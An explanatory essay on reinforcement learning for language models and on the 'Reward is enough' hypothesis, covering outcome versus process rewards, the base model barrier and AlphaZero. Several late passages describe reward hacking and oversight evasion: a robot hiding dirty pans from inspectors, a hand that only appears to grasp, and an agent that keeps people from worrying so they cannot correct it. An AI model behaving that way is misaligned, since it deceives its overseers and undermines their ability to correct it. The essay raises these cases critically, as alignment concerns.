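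In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported the best-known result of this kind. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the requested format. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's success rate per attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these changes.

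DeepSeek used a policy-gradient method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same problem. If two of eight responses are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces those two and discourages the other six.

R1-Zero's responses were often hard to read and mixed languages, since the reward for correctness didn't depend on readability or on using a single language. How much the outcome reward achieved also depended on the starting model. The same training worked less well on a smaller base model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on the AIME problems with reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it to imitate responses from R1, a successor to R1-Zero.

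### Whether the training adds abilities

A higher success rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

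1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

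Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image problems across several model families. Trained models scored higher when k was small, but base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, the success rate on training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

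They concluded that the training they studied made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but made their solutions somewhat less varied. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one beat its base model at every k they tested.

In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to k = 1,024.

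They also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. GRPO tends to make sound attempts more likely because their average reward of 0.9 is above the overall average, and flawed attempts less likely because their average of 0.1 is below it. The argument fails if some flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does.

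The reply seems right about the AIME, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute. Wen and colleagues compared one main pair of models, only in mathematics, and an 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning. Training had less effect on two easier tests and brought no improvement on the test where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap. Yue and colleagues had also checked by hand some of the reasoning on AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They could judge six of these problems clearly, and five had at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses can't easily explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass every test case. However, Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems.

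A language model can improve even when its rewards carry no information. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used random rewards to train a model that was already strong in mathematics on just 100 problems, and its test scores rose. Random rewards go most often to the responses a model already produces most often, and repetition on a few problems strengthens those responses. This helps only if the responses are good. The same training cut another model's score on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. A gain after training is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything from the reward.

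Whether outcome rewards can produce a new ability also depends on what counts as new. Suppose a hard problem needs three skills that the base model rarely gets right, so it almost never gets all three right in one attempt. If the training set also contains easier problems that each need only one of these skills, outcome rewards can raise the success rate on each skill to 90%, and the model then solves the hard problem about 73% of the time. The training only made existing behaviours more common, but the model can now solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

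Mathematical discoveries in 2026 show that systems starting from human text can go beyond what people have written. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, found with the AI model Fable. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes a central hypothesis of computer science.

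These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat known solutions. But they don't isolate the effect of reward. For that, we would need to know how often the same base models, given the same tools and computing time, would have made these discoveries without reinforcement learning. We also can't infer from a discovery whether the training that led to it used only outcome rewards. And the discoveries don't show that reward would be enough for a learner without prior knowledge, since these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics.

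### The base model barrier

How much probability the starting policy gives to good behaviour is its coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the cost of training depends on it, under these assumptions:

1. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, with V choices for each token.
2. The model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
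3. Some choice of weights scores the right next token above every other by at least a fixed margin, provided that the tokens before it are right.

With an outcome reward, the model learns only whether the whole response is correct. Suppose we want the average error to be below ε, say 5%. Let q be the base model's chance of writing the correct response on a prompt near the bottom 5%, so that it does worse than this on only about one prompt in 20. The number of responses that need a reward then grows roughly as

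(1/q + 1/ε) / margin²

If q is one in 1,000, this takes a manageable amount of compute. But if the base model does no better than chance on those prompts, q is 1/Vᴺ, and the compute needed grows exponentially with the length of the response.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no other way of using the base model and outcome rewards does much better. Better pre-training doesn't remove this limit either. In the worst case, a base model trained on too few worked examples to reach an error of ε on its own is no better than chance on the prompts that matter. Outcome rewards then can't efficiently reduce the model's error much further. This limit is called the "base model barrier".

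The barrier arises for the same reason as in the combination lock. If the model has to guess a six-digit response, each wrong guess rules out only one of a million possibilities.

A process reward, given for each step on the way, changes this. In the theorem, the model can check after every token whether the response is right so far. It can try digits in the first position until one passes, keep it and move on to the second. This table compares the average amount of work needed to find one correct response:

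| Chance of choosing each token correctly | Length | Full responses tried with an outcome reward | Tokens tried with a process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 90% | 128 | about 720,000 | 142 |
| 99% | 1,000 | about 23,000 | 1,010 |

The last two rows are closer to the situation of language models. A model can be good at every step and still almost never complete a long response without a mistake. With process rewards, the amount of training needed depends on the model's chance of choosing each next token correctly when the preceding tokens are correct. It grows in proportion to the response length N instead of exponentially.

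An experiment with artificial data showed the same difference. Responses were 128 tokens long with 32 choices per token, and the prompts fell into 32 groups. For four groups, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Training on outcome rewards left these four groups near zero, while training on process rewards raised their average.

Real training is easier than the worst case because a mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, and what a model learns on easier problems can improve its chances on harder ones, as in the example with three skills. The theorem also assumes that process rewards are never wrong, but real ones sometimes are.

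Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for the barrier in a real model by comparing Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. Further training improved performance across most of the range of difficulty, but both models failed every attempt at the hardest problems. This fits the theory, though 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 tries from one it never solves.

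### Adding or removing a behaviour before training

Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage directly by changing it. They chose a film quotation as the target and prepared three versions of each of four models. They trained the first to produce the quotation some of the time, left the second untouched, and trained the third not to produce it. Then they gave each version a sparse reward for producing the exact words, with a deduction for rambling. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation before and after this training, out of 10,000 responses:

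| Model | Behaviour added | Untouched | Behaviour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The reward was the same in every row, and the result depended almost entirely on the starting point. Size didn't make up for missing coverage, since the untouched version of the largest model never produced the quotation. The 10.0% in the third row suggests that as coverage falls, learning slows before it becomes impossible, so longer training might have raised that figure.

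They repeated the test with one AIME problem, which asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. This time they also tried a denser reward, which gave partial credit for five steps of the solution. Each figure comes from 128 attempts:

| Reward | Behaviour added | Untouched | Behaviour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
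| Right answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| Partial credit for steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

Training the unmodified model with partial credit raised its success rate to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the answer earned credit. The trained model combined steps into solutions that differed from the worked solution the researchers had used.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Their results support a slightly weaker claim. The unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts, and the success rate of the model from which they had removed the behaviour stayed at zero under either reward. With partial credit, that second model's average reward did climb to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the right answer. It had apparently relearned the steps, but it still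 did not produce the final number that the researchers had trained it not to give.

Writing this reward took a lot of work for a single problem, and it required having already solved that problem. The five steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, increasing to discourage the model from stopping at the early ones. The known near-miss of 118, which counts one pair twice, earned 0.6. The reward deducted points when a response repeated itself without making progress or lacked a properly formatted answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model had to judge each response.

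### One bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. It carries less if one result is much more likely, because an expected failure is hardly news. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure carries an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when p is ½, about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. A failed proof may be thousands of tokens long, and the model receives the same 0 whether it made a slip in the last line or misread the question.

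GRPO makes the problem worse because it learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts and writes eight responses, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. Their rewards then all equal the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that task.

Process rewards show where a solution went wrong, but they require a judgement of each step. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI released about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. A cheaper method has the model finish a solution many times from each step. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed after step three but only one succeeds after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. According to Yang and colleagues, labels made this way are often worse than human ones. The method also can't locate a mistake if the model never finishes the solution correctly,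 because every step then looks equally bad.

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, while developing R1 but abandoned them. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was right, and expected the policy to exploit any learned reward model. Checking only whether the final answer is right gives less information but leaves less room for reward hacking.

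### Looking for different solutions

Instead of getting more information from each attempt, a designer can encourage the model to make more varied attempts. In Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, the model earns a bonus for responses that differ from the others in the same group. To measure difference, the method averages the model's internal activity over each response, which gives a list of numbers, or vector, h. The bonus is

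hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ is a table that records which directions the group's vectors point in. If seven responses use one approach and an eighth uses a completely different one, and we treat these as two directions at right angles, the bonus is 1/(7 + λ) for each of the seven and 1/(1 + λ) for the eighth. With λ, a small constant in the method, set to 1, that is 0.125 and 0.5. The formula therefore resembles a count of earlier visits, except that it can recognise two differently worded solutions as similar.

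A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved as many 2024 AIME problems in 80 attempts as the same model trained with GRPO alone solved in 256. With the bonus, the trained model also no longer did worse than the base model when many attempts were allowed. This suggests that the usual way of training on outcome rewards causes the loss of variety Yue and colleagues found, and that designers can avoid that loss.

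The bonus takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the internal activity. But it doesn't depend on whether a response is correct, so it can reward a nonsensical response as much as a valid proof if both are novel. Training still needs the outcome reward to distinguish the two, and the model still has to write a valid proof.

### Written feedback

A teacher who marks an answer wrong usually also explains why. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used such explanations during training to improve a model's first attempts when no feedback is available. The model answers a question, a judge writes a criticism, and the model tries again. They tested two ways of learning from this exchange:

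- In self-distillation, the model learns from its second answer as if it had written it in response to the original question, without seeing the criticism.
- In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the criticism.

They compared these methods with GRPO on single answers and with GRPO on the whole exchange, in which the model sees the criticism but learns only from the rewards. The learner had 8 billion parameters. The table shows its success rate on first attempts, and the mathematics rows give the results from one of two training sets:

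| Task | Before training | GRPO, single answers | GRPO, whole exchange | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

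Both methods beat GRPO on all five tasks, but the gains were much larger on puzzles than on mathematics. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct.

The criticism came from a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner, so some of the improvement may be knowledge transferred from a stronger model, as when DeepSeek's smaller model imitated R1. No stronger model exists to criticise the most advanced models, and expert human criticism is expensive.

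*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a stronger judge by training a second model, the verifier, alongside the first. The verifier comments on each step of a solution and is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. When a solution fails, the first model uses the comments to try again from several points up to the first reported mistake. It is rewarded only if the new answer is right, so a misleading comment usually wastes an attempt but doesn't itself earn a reward. Restarting is easy here because the state is text.

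They compared this with GRPO and with an earlier method, TANGO, that turns the verifier's comments into numerical rewards for each step. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Then GRPO | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| Then TANGO | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| Then STRIDE | 51.1% | 36.0% |

Restarts with comments led to a right answer 6.8% of the time on problems that the model had never solved in its ordinary attempts, where GRPO provides no training signal. The restarts and the comments both contributed to the gains. On MATH500, the Qwen model scored 74.6% with GRPO, 79.1% with restarts from several points but no comments, and 84.6% with restarts and comments. Adding numerical step rewards to the full method reduced the score to 82.6%.

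This method requires running and training a second model, the verifier, whose training takes up three of every 13 rounds. The verifier learned to locate mistakes without anyone labelling them, and its accuracy at this task, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8% to 68% during training. A right-or-wrong reward was therefore enough to teach one model to give another feedback much more detailed than the reward itself, although both models could already read and write before this training began.

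## The hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence

The language models in the last section had learned from a great deal of human text before they received any reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) suggests that reward could drive nearly all learning. It proposes that we can understand perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence as "subserving the maximisation of reward".

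The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff about those places so that other animals don't steal the nuts. Vision, memory and deception all help it stay fed, though it has no separate goal for any of them.

"Reward Is Enough" also describes an agent that gets +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. A mediocre collector walks along a beach, while a better one learns how tides move pebbles, persuades people to help, buys vehicles, shapes new pebbles from quarried rock and perhaps founds a corporation.

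This is a much bolder claim than saying that a designer can pay for any ability directly, for example with a reward for naming objects correctly. Here the abilities come as by-products of pursuing something else. The argument needs three premises:

1. In a rich environment, getting the most reward takes many different abilities.
2. This is true for almost any reward, even a silly one.
3. A strong enough learner, working by trial and error, will acquire those abilities.

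The claims about environments and rewards concern the best possible behaviour. Whether a learner would ever find that behaviour is a separate question, which the paper answers with a conjecture.

### What a rich environment demands

If a machine drops a pebble whenever the agent presses a lever, the agent can collect the most pebbles by pressing the lever forever, without learning about tides. So the environment has to make such abilities useful for earning reward. Silver and colleagues reply that the natural world does this, and that some form of intelligence should emerge whatever the details of the environment, just as human brains develop sophisticated abilities in very different cultures.

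But limpets live with the same tides as the pebble collector, and they have done well for a very long time without planning or language. A rich environment offers more reward to a more capable agent, but it does not force any agent to become more capable. A defender can fairly reply that a limpet's nervous system is too small to maximise anything very effectively, and the paper does limit each agent to what its machinery allows. However, the hypothesis then depends heavily on what "maximise" means.

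The discount factor matters here too. Suppose the collector can pick up 1,000 pebbles a day by hand. Or it can spend 1,000 days building a quarry, collecting nothing, and then produce a million pebbles a day for ever. These are the returns:

| Discount factor per day | Collect by hand | Build the quarry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100,000 | about 4,300 |
| 0.999 | 1 million | about 368 million |

If an agent is rewarded for collecting pebbles and its discount factor is 0.99, its optimal behaviour is never to leave the beach. "Reward is Enough" leaves open how rewards are totalled over time, allowing a discounted sum, a sum over a fixed number of steps or an average per step.

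### Whether the claim says anything

Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel rewarded for surviving, or for avoiding pain, would still need to see, move and handle things. This is plausible for any reward that is hard to exhaust. But an agent rewarded for staying still would need almost no abilities, unless something threatened to move it. The paper makes its claim about many rewards, not all of them, so such cases don't refute it, but they leave it unclear which rewards the claim covers.

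Herbert Roitblat calls the claim that reward is enough "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He argues that the paper repeats the claim without offering specific evidence for it.

The hypothesis is hard to test. "Reward is enough" quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If rewards represent goals, then an agent that earns a lot of reward in a difficult environment is intelligent more or less by definition. And if a trained agent is stupid, a defender can always say that the environment was too simple or the learner too weak.

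The objection works well against the general hypothesis, but less well against the conjecture about learners. Researchers could fix an environment, a reward, a learner and a computing budget, write down which abilities they expect the agent to learn, then train it and check whether it learns them. One failure wouldn't refute the conjecture, but repeated failures with stronger and stronger learners would count against it.

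Vacslav Glukhov objected in 2022 that reward maximisation doesn't explain intelligent abilities. He compared the hypothesis to radical behaviourism and to the economist's imaginary person who only maximises gain. Knowing that memory helps a squirrel find its nuts doesn't tell us how the squirrel remembers. Silver and colleagues could accept much of this, because they claim to explain why an ability exists. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles might eat it, and a researcher who sets "classify crocodiles" as a task leaves out that reason. They also distance themselves from behaviourism, since their agents can build up and use an internal state. But anyone who wants to build an agent with a squirrel's memory needs to know how that memory works, and Silver and colleagues explicitly leave the nature of the agent aside.

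(Vamplew and colleagues wrote their case against scalar reward as a reply to this paper.)

### Whether nature maximises a reward

The examples from nature depend on animals having something like a reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success is one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence, and that a baby learns by maximising an internal reward that promotes reproductive success.

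Hamidi and Deacon doubt that evolution fits this description. If no common scale can rank a grass-eater's way of life against a grasshopper-eater's, then "evolution maximised a reward" is a loose metaphor. They prefer to think of learning as continuing adaptation rather than a search for the best answer to a fixed problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* had already criticised the field for treating learning as something that ends when the agent finds a solution. Silver and colleagues are close to this view, because they also describe an agent that has to keep adapting throughout one long life.

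The two critical papers also point out that reinforcement learning has no worked-out account of what an agent is. In the squirrel example, minimising hunger is already the goal before learning starts, so the example can't explain how a creature comes to have goals of its own. Hamidi and Deacon look for an answer in theories of the origin of life.

These are good objections to the hypothesis as a theory of animals. They are much weaker objections to it as an engineering plan, because engineers can choose a reward and train an agent on it whether or not animals work that way.

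### What AlphaZero had besides its reward

The best evidence that a learner can acquire many abilities from one simple reward is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started from random play, and its only reward came at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

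After four hours of training, AlphaZero was better at chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish after training finished, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it also discovered for itself the 12 openings people play most often.

In Go, researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of them together from one reward, so they did not have to be combined afterwards. *Reward is enough* rightly emphasises this result.

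It is also a striking success for a sparse reward. A game with three possible results carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, so the results of all 44 million chess games in the training run would fit into 9 megabytes. But AlphaZero had a good deal of help:

- It knew the rules perfectly. It could work out where any sequence of moves would lead without playing it, and the program ruled out illegal moves.
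- It searched. Before each move in training, it ran 800 simulations from the current position. The search generally chose better moves than the neural network would have chosen alone, and training pushed the network towards the search's choices. Every position therefore taught it something, not just the last one, and training went through about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats.
- It played against itself, so it always had an opponent of its own strength. A beginner that had to learn by playing Stockfish would have lost practically every game.
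- It played an enormous number of games. Thousands of specialised chips generated the 44 million chess games in nine hours. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years.

The reward was also exactly right, which is unusual. The rules of chess define winning, so nobody had to find a proxy for it.

Roitblat also objects that assumptions are hidden in the representation. Somebody decides what the learner can perceive and do before it receives any reward. For chess, AlphaZero received the board as a stack of 119 grids, some of which recorded castling rights and repeated positions, and it chose from a list of 4,672 possible moves. Nobody can supply a list like that for an agent that collects pebbles.

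AlphaZero's developers also tried a plainer encoding of the moves. Training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical, so the learner wasn't relying on one clever encoding. But people who knew the rules had designed both versions, and neither left out anything that mattered. Giving the learner the rules turned out to be less essential, since DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero in 2019 using a model of each game that it had learned from play, though it too played a huge number of games.

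AlphaZero shows that one reward can produce many abilities when experience is easy to generate and the learner can begin by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the environments animals face. The collector on its beach has no list of moves, can't replay the morning 800 times, and gets far fewer than 44 million tries.

### What else a learner may use

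Silver and colleagues consider the worry that reward carries too little information to learn from. They answer that an agent can also use its observations to learn how to maximise reward. The title of their paper, "Reward is enough", therefore means that reward is enough as the agent's objective, even if the agent also learns from other signals.

First, the agent may learn from everything it observes. Suppose the collector has a camera that takes ten pictures a second, and finds one pebble in ten hours of walking. It then has 360,000 pictures for each reward, and can use every one to improve its predictions about waves and sand. It may also watch other collectors and copy them.

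The agent may even start with knowledge. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

They also say that in a very long stream of experience, learning is impossible without intermediate feedback. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that somebody could construct environments in which learning fails. (The combination lock that the agent sees only through ever-changing pictures would be a good candidate.)

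Given these allowances, "enough" means enough as an objective, since most of the information comes from sources other than reward. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides based on the paper, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, which is more accurate.

Innate knowledge is the most awkward of these allowances, because it's hard to say how much is too much. According to the paper, designers are likely to find useful knowledge difficult to build in, so learning will matter more in richer and longer-lived environments. Developers later found that they could build in an enormous amount by training a model to predict text, and the results of reinforcement learning came to depend heavily on that starting point. If what a model learns from predicting text counts as innate knowledge, language models are consistent with the hypothesis. But then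 almost any successful system would be, and Roitblat's complaint that the hypothesis is vague would apply again.

"Reward is enough" argues that a fixed collection of data is unlikely to be enough. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can find out what is missing from the recordings and try something new. This still looks like a sound reason to add trial and error to imitation, but not a reason to leave imitation out.

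### A brilliant pebble collector

Suppose the pebble collector becomes brilliant, as the hypothesis predicts. A stone house might weigh 50 tonnes, so the collector could break it up and shape the pieces into a million round pebbles of 50 grams each. The collector's reward function values the house at a million and gives no value to the people inside.

This agent would confirm the hypothesis as well as any other agent, because it would need perception, planning and motor control to knock down houses efficiently, and social intelligence to get the owners to leave first.

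The paper's other examples can fail in the same way. Its kitchen robot maximises cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection", and learns to predict messes from conversation and to encourage small children to make fewer of them. A robot that can do this can probably also predict when the inspector is coming and hide the dirty pans.

Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about ability, not good behaviour, and they say that the ability to generate intelligence may often be independent of the goal. This should worry anyone who hopes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will behave well by itself. If almost any reward can produce an able agent, then an agent's ability is almost no evidence that its reward was a good one, and the designer still has to get the reward right.

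### Rewards that change with feedback

Silver and Sutton returned to this problem in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems are running out of useful things to learn from human data, and should learn mainly from their own experience over long periods. They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning based on measurable results in the world, such as a heart rate, an exam mark or a carbon dioxide level. If people instead rate an action before seeing its results, the agent can't discover ideas better than those its raters can recognise.

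No single measurement captures what a user wants, so one proposal is to train a neural network that selects measurements and combines them into a reward. The user's feedback is then used to adjust the network.

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the agent's reward is initially 1 point for every thousand steps the user takes and 2 points for every hour of sleep. An early-morning run adds 5,000 steps but reduces sleep by 1.5 hours, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2 points and the agent recommends it. After a week of these runs, the user complains of exhaustion, and the reward for sleep rises to 4 points per hour. The run now scores 5 − 6 = −1, and the agent stops recommending it.

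Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of such feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning. They also think the feedback would let people correct a bad reward gradually. For example, if an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

The proposal is better than a fixed reward, and it should work well for early runs because the user notices the tiredness, it does no lasting damage, and the agent can't prevent the complaint. But if the weights follow the user's satisfaction, the agent's real target becomes that satisfaction, which it can raise by making the user fitter or only making them feel fitter. Similarly, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

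The paperclip example is harder because correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent lets them fix it. An agent that plans far ahead and cares about its current reward has a reason to keep people from worrying, much like the hypothetical agent that behaves well only while people can still shut it down. Silver and Sutton would need the agent to care about the purpose of the feedback, which adjusting the weights doesn't by itself ensure.

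### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* calls its planned system a "superlearner", which would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It would do this with no pre-training and no imitation. (Sequoia is one of the company's main investors, so this is partly a sales pitch.)

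This goes well beyond the 2021 paper, which allowed both innate knowledge and learning by watching others.

Investors backed the idea in April 2026, when the company raised $1.1 billion in what it says was Europe's largest ever seed round. Quartz (2026) values it at $5.1 billion and lists Nvidia and Google among the investors. The British Business Bank contributed $20 million, and the state's Sovereign AI Fund also invested. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* presents the company as an alternative to AI that copies what people already know. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing.

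Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported in September that the company had hired six senior people. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms and will run reinforcement learning at the company. The article covers people, money and computing, but no research results.

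AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games of StarCraft and then improved through reinforcement learning. Ineffable is giving up the help of human examples, which some of its own staff used for AlphaStar, even though the world is far more complicated than StarCraft.

If the superlearner works, it will be much better evidence for the hypothesis than a language model could be. It would still matter where the agent got help, because Sequoia describes it as learning "in a world built to teach it", and whoever builds such a world can put a lot of knowledge into it. For example, an agent playing at random opens the combination lock with 20 positions about once in a million attempts. A builder could start the agent on a lock with one position and add another each time it succeeds. If the agent remembers what worked, each new position takes two attempts on average, so it opens the full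 lock after about 40. The reward is 1 for an open lock in both cases, and the agent never sees a human example, but the builder has put knowledge into the order of the locks.

Language raises a similar difficulty. An agent cannot learn English from experience in a world where nobody speaks or writes it. To talk to people, the superlearner will have to learn from their words at some point, even if it encounters those words as experience rather than in a training set. The 2021 paper counts teachers and libraries as parts of the environment. By that standard, an agent could read an entire library in pursuit of reward and still support the hypothesis, but it would hardly have learned without human data.
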